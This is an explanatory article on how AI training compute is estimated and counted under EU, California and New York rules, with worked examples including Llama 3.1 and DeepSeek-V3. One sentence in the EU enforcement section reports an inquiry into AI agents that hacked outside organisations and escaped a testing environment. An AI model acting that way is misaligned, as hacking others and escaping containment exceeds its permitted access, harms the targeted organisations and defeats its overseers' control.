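# How to count the compute that went into training an AI model

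## What a training-compute figure is and how it is estimated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models of different sizes and dates, and regulators now use it to decide which models need extra oversight. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 followed by 24 zeros. In the European Union, developers of models above 10^25 operations have additional duties on testing, incident reporting and security.

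Developers and outside researchers estimate a model's total training compute rather than measuring it directly. They work either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from the chips used and the hours they ran. Both methods require deciding which operations to count, and no agreed standard settles all of those choices.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Before training, software splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the model runs on these tokens and outputs a prediction of each next token. A backward pass then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have changed the prediction error. The training software uses these results to adjust the parameters, and the cycle repeats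 over trillions of tokens.

Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Many authors write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide on a personal blog, gives the example of Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and so can do at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

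A training-compute figure depends on what counts as one operation. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. Chip makers count that instruction as two operations in their advertised speeds, but some researchers and some measuring software count it as one, which halves the total for the same training run. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, counts two to match the chip makers, as its *Estimation* explains.

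### Where the rule of six comes from

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies that list by a grid of parameters. Each parameter is multiplied by one number, and the product is added to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so a forward pass takes about 2 × (number of parameters) operations per token.

The backward pass costs about twice as much. At every layer the software has to calculate two things, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which it needs in order to adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it passes back to the layer before. Each calculation takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass did, which gives 4 per parameter. The adjustment itself adds very little, because developers usually run a large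 batch of examples through the model and change the parameters once for the whole batch. Two forward and four backward make six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

This is the architecture-based estimate. If the developer runs the same text through the model several times, the tokens count each time.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so this rule gives 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 × 10^12, operations per token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates the total under the same rule at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Dividing that total by the operations per token implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text.

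The rule leaves out arithmetic that involves no parameters. Modern language models use attention, which compares each token with other tokens in the same text, and the compute this takes per token grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% used texts of 131,000. When Erben and colleagues included attention, the total rose to 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. They recommend the simple rule for most purposes, which seems reasonable for a model like this one.

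The rule works only when the texts are short enough relative to the model's size. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* treats attention as a small correction while the text is shorter than twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a similar test in a footnote, but it compares the text length with the number of parameters. By that test, a model with a million parameters would easily pass on texts of a million tokens, even though attention would account for most of its compute. The footnote probably should refer to the model's width instead of its parameter count.

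The rule is also less accurate for small models. Epoch AI's standard worked example is the 2017 model from the paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design that most language models still use. The model had 213 million parameters. Epoch AI adds up the operations in each layer and gets 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass, and by 7.5 billion tokens, gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, or about two hours' work for one H100 at peak speed. The rule of six gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is more than a third too high. Most of the excess comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers without doing any arithmetic. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, such tables hold only a tiny share of the parameters.

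Two other complications affect large models more. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the formula should include only those active parameters.

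### Estimating from the hardware

The second method ignores the model's design and starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, even on a chip that runs all day, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models.

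The European Commission works through this formula for an unnamed image generator with a billion parameters. The model's public documentation lists 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or 7.2 × 10^8 seconds. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s, at which the chips could have done 2.16 × 10^23 FLOP. It also assumes 50% utilisation, which reduces the total to 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, and rounds this to 10^23.

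The developer supplied only the hours and the type of chip, so the total depends heavily on the assumed utilisation of 50%. At 30%, the bottom of Epoch AI's typical range, it would be 6.5 × 10^22. The difference matters because the Commission uses a threshold of 10^23 to decide whether an image generator is likely to count as a general-purpose model. On these inputs, the model reaches that threshold at a utilisation of about 46%, which is an ordinary value. Because of this kind of uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture when it has enough information.

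The hardware formula is still useful for designs where the rule of six works badly, including some image models that apply the same parameters many times to different parts of a picture. It also helps with planning, because it can estimate how long a training run will take. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. If we assume 40% utilisation for illustration, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 68 days, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues report as usual for leading models.

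### Why anyone wants the number

Regulators would rather measure what a model can do or how dangerous it is, but training compute is a substitute that is available earlier. A model has no measurable abilities until it exists, and testing it afterwards is slow and contested.

One argument for measuring training compute comes from a comparison of 231 language models, cited by Erben and colleagues, in which models trained with more compute tended to have lower error in predicting the next token. Developers have acted on that pattern, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The European Commission adds that the number of parameters and the amount of training data both matter, and that compute combines them in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily.

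A company that reserves thousands of chips for months has to plan its training run in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will cross a threshold. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text.) Large runs also leave records, such as chip logs and data held by cloud providers, which an outsider could in principle check without seeing the model's design. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly applies to companies that can afford to comply.

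The weak point is inferring ability from prediction error. Compute predicts average performance across many tasks fairly well, but it predicts performance on any single task poorly. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% of the original compute. Methods also improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. The models that exceed a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable over time, but also more ordinary.

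The study therefore recommends using thresholds only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer inspection, and raising the EU's main threshold tenfold, to 10^26. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and can bring a model under the stricter rules on other grounds. Compute seems good enough for deciding which models to inspect first, but it is a much weaker guide to what an inspector will find.

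### The thresholds in December 2026

Four thresholds matter for the cases that follow.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines on the EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission treats the model as probably "general-purpose", with documentation and copyright duties | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
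| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties on evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | Same dates |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | "Frontier model" status, with public reports and incident reporting | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | "Frontier model" status, with similar duties | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

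The two European thresholds differ in legal force. Legislators wrote 10^25 into the Act, while 10^23 is the Commission's own working criterion, set out in guidelines that do not bind developers. A model above 10^23 can still fall outside the general-purpose category, for instance if it can only transcribe speech. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws, gives the same date for the AI Office's new enforcement powers. Amendments to the Act had come into force a few days earlier. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the changes include later deadlines for many "high-risk" systems, but that category depends on how a system is used and has no compute threshold.

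The American laws share their wording. The California statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations as the bill text from the New York State Senate. Both laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the statute page, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Some news coverage from November 2026 gives the impression that it already applies, but the state had only opened its registration portal, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

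California's figure may change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The statute directs the department to favour definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

### A line that a convention can move

The compute figure for a single training run depends on what is counted and how. For an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens of training text, the rule of six gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. If attention adds the same proportion as it did for Llama, the total rises to 1.03 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Counting a full recomputation of the forward pass would raise the rule-of-six figure to 1.28 × 10^25, while treating each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation would cut it to 4.8 × 10^24.

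The Commission's guidelines settle part of this, for example by letting developers leave out recomputation. But developers may choose their own estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%, so 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.03 × 10^25 could both be acceptable answers for the same model.

A developer may have trained the model on text that another model wrote, trained it to imitate a larger teacher model, or started from parameters that another company had already trained. Including or excluding the compute used for that earlier work can change the total far more than including or excluding attention does. It therefore matters which convention a published figure follows, whether an outsider could tell, and whether the developer had something to gain from a lower number.

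## Rival written rules for deciding what to include

Since 2024, European officials, American state legislators, an industry group and academic researchers have all written rules for what goes into a training-compute total. All the rules count the main training run, but they differ on whether to include compute that helped make the model without changing its parameters, such as compute used to generate training text, try designs that the developer later dropped, or train a teacher model.

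Only the laws are binding. The European Commission's guidelines describe how it will enforce the EU AI Act, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final authority to interpret the Act. The industry and academic rules are proposals.

### The Commission's test: did the compute contribute?

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 applies to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". According to a recital, an explanatory passage printed before the law's articles, this includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset).

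To help developers apply the recital, the European Commission tells them in the annex to its guidelines to count, as a general rule, "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The recital uses "intended" instead of "contributed", and this difference can change the total. Suppose a developer spends 10^24 operations generating training text, finds the text useless and throws it all away. That compute seems to count under the recital, because the developer intended it to improve the model. It does not count under the guidelines, where the Commission lists failed experiments in synthetic data generation among the things a developer may leave out.

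That list of exclusions settles more cases than the general rule. Developers may leave out model evaluations, recomputation to save memory, and the training of teacher models and auxiliary models such as those that score answers. They may also leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory runs that lead to a more efficient training method.

Some of these exclusions follow from the general rule. Evaluations, for example, do not improve a model. Others contradict the rule, because a teacher model contributes to its student's capabilities, and a trial run that shows engineers how to set up the real one contributes to the final model's. The Commission's reason is probably practical, since it is hard to say how much of a research programme belongs to one model. As a result, developers cannot rely on the general rule alone and have to consult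 the list, which the Commission warns may change.

The 30% error margin applies to the reported figure, so a developer could acceptably report a model whose true total is exactly 10^25 FLOP as anything from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25. The annex does not explain what a developer should do when the estimate falls below the threshold but the margin reaches above it. Developers have to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. According to answers published by the European Commission, they give technical documentation, including details of computational resources, to the EU's AI Office on request. The public may therefore never see which convention a developer used.

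According to the same answers, a developer whose model is above the threshold can try to avoid the extra duties by arguing that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The European Commission's page for the guidelines still offered the July 2025 version in May 2026, and the Commission does not seem to have amended the annex since enforcement began in August. No public decision seems to have depended on how a developer counted compute. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the office expected developers to have checked already whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose status and systemic risk. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules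 face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the best-known investigation so far, an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The open question there is whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, not how training compute was counted.

### Is paragraph 118 circular?

Paragraph 118 of the guidelines gives "training compute" two meanings. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it means compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, it means the cumulative total under the general rule. (Paragraph 15 sends readers to paragraph 115 for the definition, apparently by mistake, since 115 is about enforcement dates.)

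This looks circular, because a developer needs the model's risk category to choose a definition and needs a compute figure to find the category. The Commission mostly avoids the problem by also applying the cumulative definition "for the purpose of assessing whether" a model has systemic risk. Every developer therefore uses the cumulative total for the 10^25 test. If the model falls below that threshold, the developer uses the direct count for everything else, including the 10^23 test for whether the model is general-purpose at all.

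The circle still affects one unusual kind of model. An example would be a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens of text, all written by the developer's own unreleased model with 400 billion active parameters. By the rule of six, training takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating text needs only forward passes, at 2 operations per parameter per token. If the developer generates 16 trillion tokens and discards half, generation takes 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP.

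The direct count puts this model below 10^23, so it is probably not general-purpose, and only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act. The cumulative count puts it above 10^25, so it presumably does have systemic risk. Each result therefore supports using the count that produced it, and paragraph 118 is consistent with both. This would be a wasteful way to make a small model, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, so the Commission could settle the matter by looking at what the model can do.

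The official figure also jumps at the threshold. Suppose two invented models each needed 6 × 10^24 FLOP of direct training. One developer used another 3.9 × 10^24 on private synthetic data, for a cumulative total of 9.9 × 10^24. The other used 4.1 × 10^24, for a total of 1.01 × 10^25. The totals differ by 2%. Under paragraph 118, however, the training compute is 6 × 10^24 for the model below the threshold and 1.01 × 10^25 for the model above it, which is 68% higher. Anyone comparing the two figures would need to know which definition each developer used. The jump could also affect anyone who modifies such a model, because their duties depend on whether they use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

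### Two questions about the parameters

Erben and colleagues, whose expert group also advised the Commission on its guidelines, propose a different test. They start by counting all computation that contributes directly to updates of the final model's parameters. For doubtful cases they ask two questions, and a yes to either means that the compute counts:

- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
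- Does it create inputs that depend on the model's current state?

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why Erben and colleagues include the question about inputs. For each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the result took only about 10^11 FLOP. The search did not change any parameters, but it produced positions suited to how well the program played at that moment, and these would have been much less useful for training a different program. Erben and colleagues therefore count the search. Counting only the parameter updates would leave out more than 99% of the compute.

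Erben and colleagues use the same question to exclude compute used to produce material that other developers could reuse. Their example is a late stage in the training of Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. The developers collected answers from several models, had another model grade them, and trained Tülu to favour the better ones. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute for the answers and the grades, because these could help train any model. They count the step in which a frozen copy of Tülu assigned a probability to each answer, because those probabilities are useful only for training Tülu.

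In this case the distinction hardly affects the total. Training the model and running the frozen copy together took 8 operations per parameter per token. With 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, that comes to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the original model had taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 80,000 times as much.

A developer can apply this test by looking at how the training process fits together, without judging how much each part helped. But reusable data can still make a model much more capable. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute for reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the Act's recital lists synthetic data generation as something to count. The Commission followed the recital and counts this compute when the data are private.

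Erben and colleagues also want developers to submit both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by an average factor of 1.4. In their main text, they recommend combining the two estimates with the geometric mean, the square root of their product. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, this is about 18% above the lower one. In their annex, they instead recommend the harmonic mean, which gives slightly more weight to the smaller number. The inconsistency is probably an oversight, but it could determine whether a model crosses the EU threshold. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, just above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, just below it.

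Erben and colleagues round the 18% up to 20% and use it as a cut-off for record-keeping. Developers would not have to track minor activities in detail if these add up to less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. A developer would certify that the untracked part is below 20%, so it would need at least a rough idea of that part's size. They defend the cut-off on the grounds that thresholds operate on a scale of tenfold differences. That seems fair for a model far from a threshold. But a developer with a total of 1.01 × 10^25, of which 19% goes untracked, would count only 8.2 × 10^24 and fall below a threshold of 10^25.

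### The industry brief and its critics

The earliest of these proposals, *Measuring Training Compute*, came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. It makes seven recommendations but gives no general test for what to count. The Forum excludes recomputation because it does not make the model more capable, and discarded branches because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". These reasons suggest that, roughly, compute counts if its results ended up in the final model. The brief does not mention synthetic data or distillation.

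The Forum accepts either a formula based on the model's design or a calculation from chip records. It describes the chip calculation as chip-days multiplied by peak speed, with no adjustment for utilisation. At 40% utilisation, that would overstate the total by a factor of 2.5. The overestimate is acceptable for a first check, because a developer whose inflated figure is below the threshold doesn't need a more precise one.

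The Forum also lets developers use approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring the lookup tables that turn tokens into numbers. Attention accounted for about 6% of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, so Meta would have had to include it under this rule but could have left it out under the Commission's 30% margin. But the Commission's margin is meant for honest errors in either direction, while the Forum's 5% and the 20% in Erben and colleagues' study cover compute that a developer knowingly leaves out, which normally lowers the total.

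The Forum also recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, as the Commission and Erben et al. do. If more than one variant of a foundation model exceeds a threshold, the Forum recommends that the developer report only the best variant in each period of, say, six months.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that the Forum's rules would let developers hide large parts of their work. They propose seven principles. The broadest is to count everything a developer uses to develop a model, including arithmetic the model did not strictly need, such as multiplications by zero. Developers would also count abandoned branches and work outside the training run, such as preparing data or training a teacher model.

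Casper and colleagues let developers leave out the compute behind models and data that others have released openly, because the amount is often impossible to trace and everyone has access to the results anyway. They suggest that regulators still count the compute behind anything the same developer released within about the previous six months, to stop developers from publishing a half-finished model and then leaving out its compute.

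Developers may also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues do not want a counting rule to discourage safety work, but they would require an auditable justification for each exemption. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques because these can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are often hard to separate. An exemption for safety evaluations seems easy enough to defend, but one for training is harder to defend because the same run often teaches a model to be both safer and more useful.

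Casper and colleagues' other principles deal with procedure. They would accept reasonable estimates, require itemised reports that regulators can audit, and update the standards regularly. They would also set separate thresholds for compute and money, either of which could bring a model under the rules. With only one threshold, a developer could stay under it by switching between human-written data, which are expensive but need almost no compute, and machine-generated data, which are cheap but need a lot.

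Their objections to the Forum's brief are only partly convincing. They object to "context-dependent" calculations, but the Forum uses the phrase for the choice between a formula and chip records. It does not let developers choose which activities to count. Still, an average gap of 1.4 between the two methods could move a model across a threshold, and a developer who can choose the method has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

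They also object that the Forum would count only end-to-end training, in which all the parts of a model learn together. But the Forum does count all of the compute if a developer trains several models separately, combines them and trains the result further. If the models merely work side by side, it counts each one separately. This leaves a gap, because a company could build a product from ten specialised models of 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, with software that sends each question to the most suitable one, and no model would reach 10^26. Erben and colleagues would also count the ten separately, arguing that such a combination rarely has abilities that none of its models had.

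### What the American laws name

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for the "quantity of computing power" used to train a model. In the text archived by AGORA, that quantity "shall include" the compute for the first training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores given to its answers) or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

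New York's law now has the same list, as the bill text from the New York State Senate shows. An earlier version covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute, and any model distilled from one of these, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature removed the cost condition and the distillation clause, and the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Casper and colleagues would probably have wanted to keep the distillation clause. The cost condition differed from what they had in mind, because a model had to meet it as well as the compute threshold.

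Neither law mentions synthetic data, teacher models, merging, abandoned branches or recomputation. The word "include" allows counting more than the listed activities, but a developer could argue that a model is "trained" only by operations in its own training runs. Neither definition specifies an error margin or a method of estimation. Both laws can apply before a total exists, because they cover a developer who has started training and intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

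The New York office that administers the law may adopt regulations to implement it, and these could presumably fill some of the gaps in how to count compute. California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature. SB 53 instructs it to favour simple definitions that let developers know before training begins whether the law covers them. Both preferences point towards a narrow count, since a developer can plan the main run in advance but may not know how much synthetic data it will generate.

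The department must also follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes, but two earlier federal rules are no longer in force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at the same 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Casper and colleagues, an export rule of January 2025 controlled exports of the parameters of models above 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department later rescinded that rule.

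### One project under five rules

A hypothetical project shows how much these rules differ. The compute amounts below are assumptions, in units of 10^24 FLOP. "Not named" means that the rule's text does not mention the activity, so a developer would have to interpret the text.

| Activity | Amount | EU guidelines, cumulative | Expert study's two questions | Industry brief | Seven academic principles | California and New York |
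|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 7.0 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Parameter updates in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.5 | Counts | Counts | Not named | Counts | Counts |
| Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning | 1.0 | Counts | Counts | Not named | Counts | Probably counts |
| Generating private, reusable training text | 2.0 | Counts | Left out | Not named | Counts | Not named |
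| Recomputation to save memory | 1.0 | Left out | Left out | Left out | Counts | Not named |
| Abandoned branches | 3.0 | Left out | Left out | Left out | Counts | Not named |
| Tests of the model's abilities | 0.2 | Left out | Left out | Not named | Counts | Not named |
| **Total** | **14.7** | **10.5** | **8.5** | **7.0 to 10.7** | **14.7** | **8.5 to 14.7** |

The highest total is more than twice the lowest. The project exceeds the EU threshold, which is 10 on this scale, under the Commission's rule but falls below it under the test that Erben and colleagues proposed. Under their 20% cut-off, the developer could also leave the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning untracked, which would reduce the total from 8.5 to 7.0.

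The 30% margin makes the disagreement over synthetic data hard to see. Suppose the developer leaves out the generated text and reports 8.5, when the correct figure under the guidelines is 10.5. The correct figure is within 30% of the reported one. A developer who knows about the omission could hardly call 8.5 its best judgement, but someone who saw only the total would have no reason to question it.

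### Following capability or keeping records

A broad count tracks a model's abilities better than a narrow one in cases like AlphaGo Zero, where most of the useful computation happened outside the parameter updates. It also removes an easy way to lower the total. Under a narrow count, a developer could report a smaller number for an equally capable model by shifting compute from the training run to generating better training text.

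The argument for a narrow count is that developers already have the records. They know the number of parameters and tokens in the main run before it starts, and they can make a second estimate from the chip logs. To count the compute used to generate synthetic data, they would also need to know which model wrote each batch of text and how much text they discarded. If the text came from another company's model, they may not know how large that model is. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from what the developer paid, which is workable but crude.

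The broadest count, however, is not the best guide to a model's capability, because it includes abandoned branches and evaluations that add nothing directly to the finished model. Erben and colleagues similarly note that merging two models can double the compute without doubling the capability. Casper and colleagues accept some of this imprecision because their main aim is to stop developers from moving work into exempt categories.

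The broadest count is not necessarily the hardest to record. A company's chip logs and cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it uses, and the main difficulty is dividing the total between projects. The Commission's cumulative count probably tracks capability more closely than either the broadest or the narrowest count, but it requires more detailed records. A developer has to know which generated text helped produce the final training set and which experiments only taught its staff something. If it generates text in an experiment and later adds the best tenth to the training data, the compute for the whole batch arguably starts to count, and only the developer's own logs would show the change.

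## DeepSeek-V3: which parameters count in a sparse model

All of these rules count the main training run, but for a mixture-of-experts model the rule of six can give two totals for that run. The total is much higher if the developer enters all the parameters than if they enter only the active ones. In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter, so the two totals are the same.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how far apart the answers can be. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active parameters per token, and its pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives:

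- on active parameters, 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- on total parameters, 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The two figures differ by a factor of 18, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 lies between them. Only the lower figure estimates the arithmetic that DeepSeek's chips did.

### How a token reaches its experts

In each layer of a language model, attention comes first, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that single network with many smaller ones, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three are mixture-of-experts layers. Each of those 58 layers has 256 routed experts, each of which processes only some of the tokens, and one shared expert, which processes all of them.

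For each token, the layer goes through four steps:

1. The token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers. A small component called the router holds a list of the same length for each routed expert. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.
2. The router adds a small correction to each score and picks the eight experts with the highest results.
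3. Those eight experts and the shared expert process the token. The other 248 do nothing.
4. The layer adds up the eight outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher original scores, and then adds the shared expert's output and the token's original numbers.

The correction in step 2 spreads tokens evenly across the experts. Without it, the router might send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest barely trained. After each training step, the software lowers the correction for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. With an even spread, each routed expert processes 8/256 of the tokens, or about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion. Training therefore adjusts all 671 billion parameters, but adjusts most of them using only about 3% of the tokens.

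The layout also explains both parameter counts. If each expert consists of three grids of 7,168 × 2,048 parameters, a common arrangement, it has about 44 million parameters. All the experts in the 58 layers then hold 656.5 billion, which leaves 14.5 billion for the rest of the model. One token uses nine experts per layer, or 23 billion parameters across the 58 layers. Adding the 14.5 billion gives 37.5 billion, close to DeepSeek's figure of 37 billion.

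### Why idle parameters add no operations

When the router does not choose an expert for a token, the chips do no multiplications with that expert's parameters for that token. The expert also has no effect on the prediction, so the backward pass has nothing to calculate for it.

The software adjusts all 671 billion parameters, but only once per batch, and for most of the training a batch held about 63 million tokens. Even at 20 operations per parameter, these updates would add about a millionth to the total compute.

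The higher figure is also physically implausible. Doing 6.0 × 10^25 operations in the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for pre-training would require each chip to average about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly three times the peak speed of the similar H100 even with 8-bit numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an outside estimate of 2.9 × 10^24 operations, based on general formulas for training compute, which is about 12% below the active-parameter figure.

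### Which number the rules ask for

In its annex, the European Commission gives the rule of six only for "some dense" large language models and defines the parameter count as the total number of parameters. It does not provide a version for mixture-of-experts models. A developer who overlooked the word "dense" and entered 671 billion would conclude that DeepSeek-V3's training compute was six times the threshold.

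The Commission's more general formula gives the right answer. It multiplies the number of passes made during training by the number of operations in a full pass, and idle experts add no operations. Erben and colleagues explicitly tell developers to count only the parameters that are active in each forward pass. It would help if the Commission added a sentence saying the same.

Erben and colleagues introduce a different confusion in their own annex. They first use "active" for the parameters that a token passes through. A few lines later, they give the formula (2 × active + 4 × total) × tokens for training in which some parameters are frozen, meaning that the software uses them but does not adjust them. This formula makes sense if "active" means "not frozen", since a frozen parameter then takes four operations per token and an adjustable one takes six. A reader who kept the first meaning and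 applied the formula to DeepSeek-V3 would get 4.1 × 10^25 operations.

### What the short formula leaves out

Attention accounts for a larger share of the compute in DeepSeek-V3 than in Llama 3.1 405B. Each layer makes 128 separate comparisons between a token and every earlier token. Each comparison takes 192 multiplications to score the earlier token's relevance and 128 to use its content, and each multiplication comes with an addition, so a layer does about 82,000 operations per earlier token. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a token has on average about 2,048 others before it. Over 61 layers, and with the backward pass included, attention adds about 31 billion operations per token. The rule of six gives 222 billion, so the total is about 253 billion.

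DeepSeek's engineers published a similar number in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They put training at about 250 billion operations per token for texts of that length, or 3.7 × 10^24 operations over all of pre-training, but don't explain how they counted. Their figure for a dense model with 72 billion parameters is 394 billion operations per token, below the 432 billion that the rule of six gives, so the close match for DeepSeek-V3 may be partly luck.

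Either way, attention adds 13% or 14%, compared with 6% for Llama, even though DeepSeek mostly trained on shorter texts. Using only a few experts reduces the feed-forward work but not the attention work, so attention makes up a larger share of the total. The rule of six therefore tends to be less accurate for sparser models.

After the main run, DeepSeek trained the model briefly on texts of 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. The batch sizes imply about 63 billion tokens in each phase. The rule of six gives 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP for the two phases together. Including attention raises the total almost fourfold, to about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still only about 3% of the main run's compute.

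DeepSeek also trained an extra module that predicts one token further ahead, which users of the finished model can discard. It has 14 billion parameters, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which is why some sources list DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion. The module's layout suggests that each token uses about 1.6 billion of its parameters, adding around 4% to the compute. That compute should count under the Commission's general rule, because the module improved the main model even if nobody runs it afterwards. When DeepSeek tested the method on an earlier model with 229 billion parameters, the share of programming problems solved rose from 44.5% to 53.7%.

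Counting attention, the long texts and the extra module brings the total to about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 21% above the short formula's result. That difference is within the Commission's 30% margin, and DeepSeek-V3 remains well below the EU threshold.

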